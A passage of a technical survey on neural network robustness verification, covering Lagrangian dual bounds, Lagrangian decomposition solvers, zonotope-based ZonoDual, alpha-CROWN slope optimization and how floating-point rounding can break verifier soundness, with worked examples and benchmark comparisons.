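Salman and colleagues later extended the result, under mild assumptions, to any activation function that acts on each neuron separately. By the theorem, if the LP bound is negative and the intermediate bounds stay fixed, optimizing over μ and λ cannot prove the property.

### The 2018 experiments

Because of this theorem, Dvijotham and colleagues ran their main experiments on networks with smooth activations, tanh and sigmoid, where the linear program did not already provide an answer. They allowed 300 seconds for each pair of test image and wrong class. They measured tightness by comparing the upper bound on the error rate under attack with the error rate that an actual attack achieved.

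On ordinarily trained image classifiers, the two nearly matched for perturbations of up to 2 pixel units (on a scale where 26 units is about 0.1). Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had published the main competing method the same year. It uses semidefinite programming, which optimizes over matrices with no negative eigenvalues, and applies only to networks with one hidden layer. It gave a nontrivial bound only on the smallest network, with 20 hidden units.

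They also verified adversarially trained networks and reported what they believed were the first nontrivial verified bounds on CIFAR-10, though they conceded the classifier was rather poor. At larger perturbations, Wong and Kolter, and Raghunathan and colleagues, had stronger results on networks trained to suit their own bounds. Certified training has since improved on the CIFAR-10 results.

Dvijotham and colleagues also applied the method to two tasks that go beyond the label of a single image. In the digit-sum task, an attacker perturbs two MNIST digits under a shared budget to push the sum of the predicted digits as far as possible from the true sum. On a sigmoid network with two hidden layers, the verified limit on this error was close to the error an attack achieved. In the other task, a model repeatedly predicts over time whether a GitHub repository will reach more than 40 commits within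 250 days. They bounded which predictions an attacker could cause at each step by changing the input features by up to 3%, then used a dynamic program to bound how often the prediction could flip.

The evidence for tightness consists of plots on small networks, most of which fall outside the range of the semidefinite programming method used for comparison. The experiments do show that the approach handles activations and input constraints that the linear program of the time did not.

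### What the anytime guarantee assumes

The proof that every multiplier gives a valid bound requires computing the minimum inside d exactly, or at least never overestimating it. The printed closed form for the sigmoid leaves out the inverse sigmoid that appears in the derivation just above it. In the numerical example, the printed formula would test z = 0.11 and z = 0.89 instead of −2.06 and 2.06. It would find a minimum of −0.620 instead of the true −0.681, so a verifier that used it could report a bound that is too high, no matter when it stopped optimizing. The printed tanh formula lists the same point twice, where one of the two should have a minus sign. These are probably misprints and not errors in the experiments.

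The intermediate bounds must also be valid. Suppose a bug made the verifier use [0, 1.2] instead of [0, 2] for z3 in the example. With all multipliers at zero, the bound becomes 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.20, which is false because f = 0.05 at the input (0.5, 0). At that input z3 is 1.5, which is outside [0, 1.2], so the minimization excludes the network's actual values there.

Dvijotham and colleagues start from interval bounds and can tighten them with the same dual, one hidden neuron at a time. The verifier can stop these runs early too. The bounds remain valid from layer to layer as long as each layer uses only bounds that the verifier has already proved.

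A supergradient step can lower the bound, as the move to λ1 = −1.1 did, so the verifier should keep the best bound it has found. That bound is valid because every bound in the ascent is. *GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such bounds in a solver for general nonlinear optimization that grew out of neural network verification. In a two-variable example with a true minimum of −2, the bound without multipliers is −5. Twenty ascent steps raise it to −3.551, which is still valid and is 0.051 below the linear program's optimum of −3.5.

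### When rounding breaks the proof

The proof above uses exact arithmetic, but computers round. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, separates two effects of rounding. The verifier may return a bound slightly too high, and the network, when executed, may differ from the mathematical function that the verifier analysed.

Attacks have exploited both. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked the exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They dimmed a natural image until the verifier only just certified it, used the verifier to find the nearby input closest to failing, and then made tiny random changes to that input until the network's actual output crossed the decision boundary. They also built a network whose weights led CROWN to a wrong result. *Getting a-Round Guarantees*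 (2022), by Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, found adversarial examples inside the certified radius of unmodified test images.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that exact arithmetic in the verifier does not solve the problem. The result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions and the precision. Computed from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. They built a neuron that computes this sum and used it as a hidden switch in Wong and Kolter's robust MNIST network. The altered network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in one precision and 0.11% in the other. Every verifier they tested, including the branch-and-bound verifiers beta-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, missed a switch tuned to a precision other than its own. All of them also missed the hardest of three switches that responded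 to the order of the additions.

These attacks need either an input extremely close to the decision boundary or weights that an attacker has chosen. Murray tested a formally verified certifier that uses exact rational arithmetic. On ordinary 32-bit networks, the counterexamples had radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, and a search over certified test images found none at the usual radii. Murray then added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. In 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding errors grew about a millionfold, and 24 of the certified images had a misclassified neighbour within the certified radius. Rounding is therefore a serious concern for a network from an untrusted source, but a minor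 one for a bound of 0.05 on a small, ordinary network.

Rounding also affects how VNN-COMP is scored. A wrong answer loses 150 points and a correct one earns 10, so the rules must define what counts as wrong. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance, so the competition could accept both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to meet the specification exactly. If its output met the specification only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still earned full points, but the result didn't count against a tool that had proved the property. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, runs in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, and Murray lists it among the verifiers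 that assume exact arithmetic both for the network and for their own calculations.

### Bounds that survive rounding

Any multipliers give a valid bound, so rounding errors in the search for them can only loosen it. The verifier can therefore run the whole search in fast arithmetic and control rounding only in the final evaluation of d, where it rounds each operation in the direction that can only lower the result. Zhou and colleagues do this for most of their bounds, using several solvers to produce multipliers and a single routine to evaluate the bound with safe rounding. The exception is their bound from gradient ascent, which they evaluate in ordinary arithmetic.

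The limits on h and z are also needed to correct for rounding, which almost always breaks equality conditions such as Wong and Kolter's by a tiny amount. *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (2024) describes a standard repair, safe bounding, which uses the limits on each variable to adjust the bound for the leftover error. If a variable has no finite limit, the repaired bound is minus infinity. Dvijotham and colleagues' dual has this repair built in. An error of 0.1 in λ1 loosened the bound by 0.15 in the example, so an error of 10⁻⁷ would loosen it by about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

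Even with safe rounding, d bounds only the mathematical network. Szász and colleagues argue that to cover the deployed network, the verifier must follow that network's order of operations, precision and rounding rules. This is possible when the deployment is deterministic, but many GPU systems vary the order of operations from run to run.

The loss in certified accuracy from accounting for rounding depends strongly on the precision of the deployed network. Murray measured this loss for GPUPoly, a bound-propagation verifier that accounts for rounding in the network. For 64-bit networks, the share of images that were both correctly classified and certified did not fall. For 32-bit networks, it fell only from 97.09% to 96.73% on MNIST, but from 41.26% to 3.00% on CIFAR-10, even though Murray's comparison undercounted the rounding. GPUPoly adds a rounding allowance to each product, and these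 allowances compound through the layers. Murray's own certifier instead computes one allowance for the output margin, and its share on CIFAR-10 fell from 35.95% to 27.52%.

Another approach is to let an untrusted solver search for a proof and have a small program check the result. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) does the checking in exact rational arithmetic. Its certificates include Farkas vectors, which are multipliers that combine a set of linear constraints into an obvious contradiction. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) works with similar proofs from verifiers that split cases and solve linear programs, where a checker must follow the whole tree of cases. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) checks CROWN-style certificates in the proof assistant Lean, with explicit rules for 32-bit arithmetic. The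 proof does not cover the fast GPU code that runs the network.

Analysing the network's program at the bit level would avoid the gap between the mathematical network and the deployed one, but current tools rarely finish. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the program verifier ESBMC, in its basic configuration, solved 162 of 912 instances correctly and ran out of time or memory on the other 750.

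## Lagrangian decomposition and its solvers

Dvijotham and colleagues' dual attaches two multipliers per hidden neuron to the network's equations. Any values of the multipliers give a valid bound, but once one of the two is fixed, a simple formula gives the best value of the other, so an optimizer that searches over both does unnecessary work. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) removes the redundant multiplier by making two copies of each hidden neuron's input and attaching a multiplier to the constraint that the copies be equal. De Palma and colleagues extended this work in 2021. Guignard and Kim had described the technique in 1987 as a way to get stronger Lagrangian bounds.

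### Two copies of every hidden value

Two parts of the network share the vector z_k. The linear layer before it produces z_k, and the ReLUs of layer k receive it. Decomposition, also known as variable splitting, gives each part its own copy: z_{A,k} for the linear layer and z_{B,k} for the ReLUs. The linear program behind the LP bound then becomes

minimize z_{A,n}, subject to
z_{A,1} = W_1·x + b_1, with x in the input region,
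z_{A,k+1} = W_{k+1}·h_k + b_{k+1}, with each pair (z_{B,k}, h_k) in its triangle,
z_{A,k} = z_{B,k}.

This is still the same problem, because the last line forces the copies to agree. It is also the only line that connects one layer to the next. One multiplier vector ρ_k per hidden layer prices violations of it, and its entries may have either sign:

q(ρ) = min [ z_{A,n} + Σ ρ_k·(z_{B,k} − z_{A,k}) ].

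For any actual input to the network, the copies are equal and the multiplier terms vanish, so q(ρ), like the earlier dual, is a valid lower bound for every choice of multipliers. It is also concave, and its maximum is again the LP bound.

### Solving the subproblems

Without the agreement constraint, the minimization separates into one problem for the input and one for each hidden neuron. Let ρ_n = −1 for the output, and let ρ̂_k = W_{k+1}ᵀ·ρ_{k+1} be the next layer's multipliers passed back through the weights. The constants sum to −Σ ρ_k·b_k, including the output layer.

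The input problem minimizes −(W_1ᵀ·ρ_1)·x. Over a box, it is solved the same way as the last step of a backward pass. Over a Euclidean ball of radius ε around x̂, the minimizer is x̂ + ε·c/‖c‖₂ with c = W_1ᵀ·ρ_1. Both papers print ρ_1 in place of c, which must be a misprint because ρ_1 and x generally have different dimensions. The error matters in an implementation, since using any point other than the minimizer can give a bound that is too high.

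Each hidden neuron has the problem of minimizing ρ·z − ρ̂·h. For an unstable neuron, the minimum of this linear function over the triangle lies at a corner:

| Corner (z, h) | Value of ρ·z − ρ̂·h |
|---|---|
| (l, 0) | ρ·l |
| (0, 0) | 0 |
| (u, u) | (ρ − ρ̂)·u |

The solver keeps the smallest of the three values. For a stable neuron, it compares only the values at l and u, as in the earlier dual.

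De Palma and colleagues also treat the sigmoid. They construct its convex hull, whose boundary consists of straight segments and pieces of the curve, and use binary search to find the point where a segment meets the curve. They need to do this only once per neuron. If only the bound is needed, the closed form from Dvijotham and colleagues' dual, with λ = ρ̂, gives the same value without the hull.

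These computations don't need a general-purpose solver. Computing ρ̂ is the operation backpropagation performs, and computing z_A from h is an ordinary forward step through a layer. Convolutional layers can use the fast routines in deep learning libraries. The subproblems are independent, so a graphics processor can solve all of them in parallel, for several hundred linear programs at once.

### The two-input example

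In the example network, ρ̂ is (−1, −1, 0.5), the output weights with their signs reversed. Three choices of ρ give these bounds:

| ρ | Constants | Input | Neurons 1 and 2 | Neuron 3 | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.20 |
| (−0.25, −0.25, 0.5) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| (−1.2, −0.25, 0.5) | −0.425 | −1.90 | −0.30 | 0 | −2.625 |

As in the earlier dual, zero multipliers reproduce interval arithmetic, and the middle row reaches the true minimum.

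The last row sets ρ1 = −1.2, which a backward pass could not do. For the two unstable neurons, ρ is minus the slope of the lower line, so this corresponds to a slope of 1.2. The line 1.2·z is not a valid lower line, since at z = 1.5 it reaches 1.8 while the ReLU returns 1.5. A bound built on it would be wrong unless the excess of 0.3 were corrected. The dual corrects it automatically through the corner (u, u), whose value is (−1.2 + 1)·1.5 = −0.30. The solver picks this corner because its value is the smallest of the three. The resulting bound is poor, mostly because of the input term, but valid, so an optimizer never needs to project ρ back into an allowed range.

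### Why it is never looser than the earlier dual

Bunel and colleagues compared q with d, Dvijotham and colleagues' dual, and proved that for ReLU networks

q(μ) ≥ d(μ, λ) for every μ and λ.

If an optimizer finds a pair (μ, λ), discarding λ and using μ as ρ gives a bound that is at least as tight.

The proof compares what the two duals do with a single neuron. Let μ̂ be the next layer's μ after it passes back through the weights. The earlier dual solves two separate problems and adds the results:

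min over z of [μ·z − λ·ReLU(z)] + min over h of [(λ − μ̂)·h].

Decomposition minimizes μ·z − μ̂·ReLU(z), which is the sum of the same two expressions with h = ReLU(z). The earlier dual does not require h = ReLU(z), so its minimum can be lower but never higher. The two duals agree when λ = μ̂, because the second expression is then zero for every h, as De Palma and colleagues added in the later version. So for a given μ, q(μ) is the best bound the earlier dual can reach over all λ.

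In the example, with μ = (−0.25, −0.25, 0.5) and λ1 = −1.1, the earlier dual gave −0.10, because h1 moved to 1.5 while z1 stayed at a point where the ReLU returns zero. Decomposition gives 0.05 for the same μ.

Salman and colleagues had already written down the earlier dual with the condition λ = μ̂ added, but they did not study how this condition affects iterative methods. The condition halves the number of multipliers to search over, from 12,488 to 6,244 for a network with 6,244 ReLUs, and the smaller space still contains the optimum.

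The theorem compares bounds only at the same multipliers. Whether decomposition gives a better bound in the same amount of time has to be tested by experiment, because the two optimizers go through different multipliers and an iteration on q takes longer.

### Starting from a backward pass

Any bound from a backward pass can serve as the starting point. If ρ_k is the pass's coefficient vector at layer k, with the sign convention of the dual network, then q(ρ) equals the pass's bound, because the smallest corner value matches the neuron's term in Wong and Kolter's objective. Both are 0 where the pass used a lower line and l·ρ where it used the upper line.

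An optimizer that starts from CROWN and keeps its best bound therefore never returns a bound below CROWN's, though this takes one extra pass. In the example, CROWN's slopes (0, 0) correspond to ρ = (0, 0, 0.5) and give a bound of −0.20. Bunel and colleagues started from Wong and Kolter's bound in 2020, and the 2021 version starts from CROWN instead because CROWN's bounds are usually tighter.

### Supergradient ascent

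The simpler of the two solvers climbs q directly:

1. Set ρ from a CROWN backward pass.
2. Solve the input problem and all the neuron problems for the current ρ. Their minimizers give z_B, h and x, and the layer equations then give z_A.
3. Add a step size times (z_{B,k} − z_{A,k}) to each ρ_k.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of iterations and return the bound.

The direction in step 3 is a supergradient of q. Where the ReLU's copy is larger than the linear layer's copy, the multiplier rises, which increases the penalty on the difference.

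From CROWN's starting point in the example, x1 = 1 with any allowed x2 solves the input problem. With x2 = 0, the linear layer's copies are z_A = (0.5, 0.5, 2). For neurons 1 and 2, the corners (l, 0) and (0, 0) tie at value 0. If the solver picks (0, 0) and sets the third copy to 2, then z_B − z_A = (−0.5, −0.5, 0), and a step of size 0.5 reaches the optimum (−0.25, −0.25, 0.5), where the bound is 0.05. If it picks (l, 0) instead, the direction is (−3, −3, 0), and the same step size leads to (−1.5, −1.5, 0.5), where the bound is −5.20. Both directions are valid supergradients, and a step of size 1/12 along the second would also have reached the optimum.

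Because of this sensitivity, the step size matters a lot, and a careful implementation keeps the best bound, although the published algorithm returns the last one. The published experiments used Adam, an optimizer common in deep learning that rescales each coordinate's step based on its recent gradients, with a step size that fell linearly from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴.

### The proximal method

The second solver avoids the choice of step size for its inner updates. Each outer iteration looks for multipliers that make q large without moving far from the current ones, ρᵗ. It maximizes

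q(ρ) − Σ (η_k/2)·‖ρ_k − ρᵗ_k‖²,

where a larger weight η_k allows less movement. This is equivalent to minimizing the augmented Lagrangian, the expression inside q plus a quadratic penalty on disagreement:

L = z_{A,n} + Σ ρ_k·(z_{B,k} − z_{A,k}) + Σ ‖z_{B,k} − z_{A,k}‖²/(2η_k).

The penalty makes L smooth but ties the layers together again, so the minimization no longer has a closed-form solution. Bunel and colleagues solve it approximately with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. Each iteration minimizes a linear approximation of L over the feasible set and moves part of the way towards the minimizer.

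The linear approximation has a convenient form. Its coefficients are g_k = ρ_k + (z_{B,k} − z_{A,k})/η_k on z_{B,k} and −g_k on z_{A,k}. This is the same problem as evaluating q, with g in place of ρ, so the three-corner rule solves it. The full algorithm is:

1. Set ρ from a CROWN backward pass, and set the copies to the minimizers of q(ρ).
2. Go through the layers in order. For the block that holds z_{B,k} and z_{A,k+1}, find the minimizers y_{B,k} and y_{A,k+1} of the linear approximation. Compute the step γ and replace the current copies by (1 − γ) times themselves plus γ times the minimizers.
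3. Repeat step 2 a small number of times. The experiments used two passes.
4. Add (z_{B,k} − z_{A,k})/η_k to each ρ_k.
5. Return to step 2. After the last outer iteration, evaluate q(ρ) and return it.

Along the line between the current copies and the minimizers, L is a quadratic function of γ, so the best step has a formula:

γ = [ g_k·(z_{B,k} − y_{B,k}) − g_{k+1}·(z_{A,k+1} − y_{A,k+1}) ] / [ ‖y_{B,k} − z_{B,k}‖²/η_k + ‖y_{A,k+1} − z_{A,k+1}‖²/η_{k+1} ],

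clipped to the range from 0 to 1. The terms with B drop out for the input block. For the output, g_n is −1 and its term in the denominator is zero.

Supergradient ascent visits only the triangle's corners, which are values a real ReLU can produce. Frank–Wolfe needs the whole triangle because it averages corners, and an average of two corners can lie off the ReLU's graph. The average always stays inside the triangle, so the copies remain feasible without projection.

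Step 5 is also necessary because the value of L at approximately minimizing copies may lie above the LP bound, so it is not a valid lower bound. Evaluating q at the new ρ gives a valid one. In the example, with η = 2 and the starting copies that worked well for supergradient ascent, the first outer iteration also moves ρ to (−0.25, −0.25, 0.5). The minimum of L in that iteration is −0.075, which is the new bound of 0.05 minus the penalty of 0.125 for moving ρ.

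The method still requires tuning η. A larger η makes the inner problem easier to solve but makes the multipliers move more slowly. De Palma and colleagues raised η linearly from 10 to 500 and added momentum, which carries 0.3 of the previous change in ρ into the next one.

### The equal-time comparison on CIFAR-10

De Palma and colleagues tested these solvers on a convolutional network with 6,244 ReLUs. It has two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 channels, then a layer of 100 neurons and ten outputs. They trained it adversarially with 50-step gradient attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8/255, and computed bounds for perturbations of up to 12/255.

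For each test image, the experiment computes an upper bound on the true class's margin over each of the nine other classes. A negative bound would prove that the network is vulnerable. The experiment therefore measures how tight the bounds are and how quickly they are computed, not the share of images that are provably robust.

Every method used the same intermediate bounds, the better of CROWN's and Wong and Kolter's at each layer. The three iterative solvers started from CROWN, and their iteration counts were set so that each took the same average time, at three different time budgets. They ran on one Nvidia Titan V graphics processor. The commercial solver Gurobi ran on four CPU cores. From loosest to tightest, with the time-limited Gurobi run listed separately at the end:

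| Method | What it does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | Sets ρ = 0 | Fastest, consistently very loose |
| Wong–Kolter | One backward pass, parallel lines | About as fast as CROWN, looser |
| CROWN | One backward pass, slopes 0 or 1 | Much tighter on average than Wong–Kolter |
| DSG+ | Adam on Dvijotham and colleagues' dual | Tighter than every single-pass method |
| Dec-DSG+ | Runs DSG+, then evaluates q at its μ | Improves on DSG+ |
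| Supergradient | Adam on q | Consistently tighter than DSG+ |
| Proximal | Frank–Wolfe on the augmented Lagrangian | Tightest of the iterative methods on average |
| Gurobi | Solves the linear program exactly | Reaches the LP bound, extremely slow |
| Gurobi, time-limited | Stops after the time of 400 proximal iterations | Much looser than full Gurobi, with little time saved |

The time-limited run did badly because each iteration of Gurobi's algorithm, the dual simplex method, takes a long time. The possible stopping points are therefore too far apart to give a useful trade-off between running time and bound tightness.

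The comparison between DSG+ and Supergradient is the clearest evidence for decomposition itself. Both used Adam with the same settings, the best found for each, so the difference comes from the dual. Dec-DSG+ tests the theorem directly. Its bounds were strictly better than those of DSG+ for most problems, but Bunel and colleagues found in the 2020 version that optimizing q from the start was better still in the vast majority of cases. They plot the distributions of the gaps to the LP bound but give no table of averages, so the ranking is easier to rely on than the size of the differences.

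On a normally trained network at 5/255, the advantage over DSG+ was larger, and DSG+ still returned loose bounds for some problems after 1,040 iterations. The proximal solver again gave the tightest bounds on average, but its results varied more from problem to problem.

The dual solvers took about three orders of magnitude more time than CROWN to compute a bound. The authors justify the extra time by the results in branch and bound. On three CIFAR-10 networks, single-pass bounds left 53% to 84% of properties undecided after an hour, compared with 3% to 20% for the proximal solver.

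### Zonotopes in place of boxes

As long as the subproblems of q treat each neuron separately within its own interval, no choice of ρ can give a tighter bound than the LP. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) keeps the decomposition but replaces the box of intermediate bounds at each layer with a zonotope. A zonotope is the set of points c + E·y, where every entry of y lies between −1 and 1, so it can represent two neurons rising and falling together.

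In the two-input example, the possible values of (z1, z2, z3) form a zonotope with centre (−0.5, −0.5, 1) and the columns of W_1 as its generators. Minimizing over it with ρ = 0 gives 0.05, the true minimum, while minimizing over the box gives −0.20. But the zonotope subproblem is the original verification problem. Jordan and colleagues prove that, in general, minimizing ρ·z − ρ̂·ReLU(z) over a zonotope is as hard as verifying a two-layer network, which is NP-hard.

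Their method, ZonoDual, therefore divides each layer's neurons into pairs and minimizes over the zonotope's two-dimensional projection onto each pair. A two-dimensional zonotope with m generators has 2m corners. The minimum lies at a corner, where the boundary crosses an axis, or at the origin, and a solver can list all these candidates in O(m log m) time before the ascent starts. After the ascent, ZonoDual merges pairs in the last layers into groups of up to 20 neurons and evaluates the dual once more, using an exact mixed-integer solver for each group. The solver can stop early because a lower bound on each subproblem is enough.

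For any fixed ρ, the result is at least as tight as with the box around the zonotope, but it may be looser than with a box from another method. The smallest box around the zonotopes of the standard construction gives exactly Wong and Kolter's intermediate bounds, and a different method may find tighter ones. ZonoDual can also minimize over the intersection of the zonotope and such a box, which takes almost no extra computation for pairs.

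In one test on an MNIST network, larger groups improved the bound far more than further ascent did. After 1,000 iterations on pairs, which took 6.0 seconds, the bound was −16.52. A single evaluation with larger groups raised it to −11.73 in another 1.4 seconds. Fifty more ascent steps with the mixed-integer solver took over 150 seconds and raised it only to −10.95. A final evaluation with still larger groups then raised it to −5.63.

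The paper's abstract claims an improvement over linear programming in both time and tightness, but the time advantage depends on the setting. When the methods bounded only the output of a six-layer MNIST network, the linear program took 4.8 seconds on average, ZonoDual on pairs took 10.9 and the proximal solver took 2.5. When they also tightened the limits on every hidden neuron in turn, the linear program took 2,132 seconds, the proximal solver took 15.4, and the proximal solver followed by ZonoDual took 51.7. The proximal solver's bounds were only slightly worse than the linear program's.

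The share of MNIST images that each method verified was:

| Network | CROWN | Proximal | ZonoDual | PRIMA | beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers of 100 | 16.0% | 19.8% | 28.5% | 51.0% | 69.9% |
| 8 layers of 100 | 18.2% | 19.1% | 21.8% | 42.8% | 62.0% |
| 5 layers of 200 | 29.2% | 33.2% | 41.8% | 69.0% | 77.4% |
| 8 layers of 200 | 25.9% | 27.4% | 29.7% | 62.4% | 73.5% |
| Small convolutional | 15.8% | 16.6% | 52.6% | 59.8% | 72.7% |

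PRIMA relaxes groups of neurons jointly. Beta-CROWN uses branch and bound, which ZonoDual and the proximal solver did not use in this comparison. ZonoDual's gain is large on the convolutional network and small on the eight-layer ones. On the convolutional network, beta-CROWN verified more images than ZonoDual and took 7 seconds on average, compared with 38 for ZonoDual. Jordan and colleagues doubted that adding branching to ZonoDual would let it overtake beta-CROWN, because beta-CROWN's bounds are so fast to compute.

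### Solvers from 2025 and 2026

Solvers designed for Lagrangian decomposition no longer appear to be state of the art. *B³-PWL* (2026), which describes a solver for piecewise-linear optimization, credits the success of GPU branch and bound in verification to alpha-beta-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with batched gradient steps. The duals in current papers also look different. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) computes its bound with a recursion from output to input, much like a backward pass. The free parameters are the slopes α and multipliers γ ≥ 0 for extra constraints that involve several neurons, and every admissible choice gives a valid bound. The recursion satisfies the equivalent of λ = μ̂ by construction, so there are no copies to reconcile.

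DeepSplit, a 2021 method by Chen, Wong, Kolter and Fazlyab, is closely related to the proximal solver. It uses operator splitting, which breaks a large convex problem into small ones and alternates between solving them.

Work on solving the linear program itself has moved to GPUs. The usual tool is the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, which alternates gradient steps on the program's variables and its multipliers and needs only matrix–vector products. According to *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025), the solver PDLP, which builds on this method, has performed well, especially on GPUs, although people long thought such methods too inaccurate for general use.

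*Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP* (2026) comes closest to the problem here. It solves many linear programs at once on one GPU and uses them to tighten the bounds on individual variables in neural network verification problems, which is the same task as computing intermediate bounds. Because the method stops when its dual conditions are only approximately satisfied, its raw result is not a safe bound. The paper therefore requires an accuracy of 10⁻⁸ on those conditions and then loosens each bound by a margin that grows with the size of the objective. For the related task of running trial solves to help choose where to branch, it estimates that one GPU matches about 26 CPU cores running the dual simplex method with perfect parallelism, which real CPUs did not achieve.

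Exact linear programming on CPUs is still useful. *Fit-LRP* (2026) uses it to optimize only the final linear bound and takes the intermediate bounds from existing methods. On safety properties of cyber-physical systems (physical machinery controlled by software), this approach greatly reduced the number of subproblems and beat GPU branch and bound on some of the hardest instances. It has no GPU support yet, which the paper describes as the main obstacle to larger systems.

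## Optimizing ReLU slopes by gradient ascent: alpha-CROWN

CROWN sets every slope by a fixed rule before its backward pass starts, which makes the pass fast but can also make the bound loose. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) keeps the pass but makes the slopes adjustable. Its method, which became known as alpha-CROWN, runs the pass, computes the gradient of the bound with respect to the slopes, adjusts them to tighten the bound, and runs the pass again. The only variables are the slopes, each between 0 and 1, and the method needs no copies of the hidden values.

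### The algorithm

To bound one output f from below, alpha-CROWN does the following:

1. Compute intermediate bounds for the hidden neurons, and set the slope α of each unstable neuron by CROWN's rule (1 if u ≥ |l|, otherwise 0).
2. Run a backward pass with the current slopes. This gives a linear function of the inputs that lies below f, and its minimum over the input region is the lower bound.
3. If this bound is the best so far, store it. If it is positive, stop, because it proves the property.
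4. Compute the derivative of the bound with respect to every slope.
5. Add the step size times the derivative to each slope, and clip the result to [0, 1].
6. Reduce the step size and return to step 2, until the iterations run out.

The clipping in step 5 keeps the bound valid, because only slopes in [0, 1] give lines that stay below the ReLU.

The method looks for max_α min_x L(x, α), where L is the linear function from step 2. Xu and colleagues' formula also minimizes over α, which would select the loosest bound. This must be a misprint, and LeCates and Wu print the correct version.

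*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives the loop as pseudocode and treats DeepPoly, a method equivalent to CROWN, as the special case with no iterations. Running T iterations takes T full backward passes.

### What the derivative measures

When the pass reaches an unstable neuron whose ReLU has a positive weight w in the current linear function, it replaces the ReLU with α·z, so the bound contains the term w·α·z. The derivative of the bound with respect to α is w times the value of z at the input where the final linear function is smallest. Increasing α therefore raises the bound if z is positive there and lowers it if z is negative. In a deeper network, the pass goes on to replace z with a linear function of the inputs, and the derivative uses the value of that function instead.

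If w is negative, the pass uses the upper line, which has no free slope, so the derivative is zero. In the version of the pass in *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a slope is a free variable only if the neuron is unstable and its weight is not negative.

As with Wong and Kolter's pass, the bound is not concave in the slopes when the network has several hidden layers, so gradient ascent can stop at a local optimum.

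Automatic differentiation removes the need to derive these formulas by hand for each network. It records the operations of a computation and applies the chain rule to them in reverse, which gives the derivatives with respect to all slopes using a small multiple of the computation in the pass itself. Xu and colleagues used auto_LiRPA, a library built on PyTorch. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that each bound-propagation operation in auto_LiRPA is a node in PyTorch's computational graph, so PyTorch can differentiate the whole pass. GPUPoly consists of low-level GPU code, and Xu and colleagues point out that computing gradients in it would take manual work.

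### The ascent on the two-input example

In the two-input example, the bound as a function of the slopes is

0.3 − |α1 + α2 − 0.5| − |α1 − α2| − 0.5·(α1 + α2).

CROWN's rule starts the ascent at (0, 0). We use a step size of 0.5 and, as PyTorch does, set the derivative of an absolute value to zero at its kink.

| Iteration | Slopes | Linear function below f | Bound | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
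| 0 | (0, 0) | −0.5·x1 + 0.3 | −0.20 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.05 | 0.05 | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| 2 | (0, 0) | −0.5·x1 + 0.3 | −0.20 | (0.5, 0.5) |

At iteration 0, the linear function is smallest at x1 = 1 for any x2. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both z1 and z2 are 0.5, which gives the derivatives in the table.

At iteration 1, the coefficients of both inputs are zero, and the pass gives a lower bound of 0.05 on f over the whole box, which equals the network's true minimum. Slopes of (0.25, 0.25) therefore prove a property that neither fixed rule proves.

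A verifier that only needs a proof stops here. If the ascent continues, it returns to its starting point. The linear function is now constant, so every input minimizes it, and setting the derivative at the kink to zero is equivalent to using the centre of the box. There z1 and z2 are both −0.5, so the gradient step makes the lines flatter. The input (0.5, 0), where the network reaches its minimum, would have given zero derivatives and left the slopes unchanged. With a constant step size, the bound alternates between −0.20 and 0.05 indefinitely.

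All of these bounds are valid, since none exceeds 0.05, but a later one can be worse than an earlier one. Along the line α1 = α2 = a, the bound is a − 0.2 up to a = 0.25 and 0.8 − 3a beyond it. The derivative does not shrink near this peak, so a constant step keeps overshooting it. Halving the step each iteration gives the bounds −0.20, 0.05, −0.075, −0.0125 and 0.01875, and later bounds approach 0.05 again. Implementations shrink the step so that the ascent converges, and store the best bound in case it converges to a worse point than one it has already visited.

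The improvement comes from the neurons' dependence on shared inputs. Chiu and colleagues prove that if the values entering a layer range over a box, some choice of slopes gives an exact bound on the layer's weighted sum of ReLUs. On the box alone, slope 0 is always the best choice and gives −0.20 in the example. A positive slope helps only because the backward pass continues to the inputs, where the terms in x1 can cancel.

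### Settings in current software

auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options*, the library's documentation page for these settings, lists a default step size of 0.5, which shrinks by 2% after each iteration. The default optimizer is Adam, the ascent starts from CROWN's slopes, and the library keeps the best iteration. MathWorks uses the same step size in MATLAB and also keeps the best iteration.

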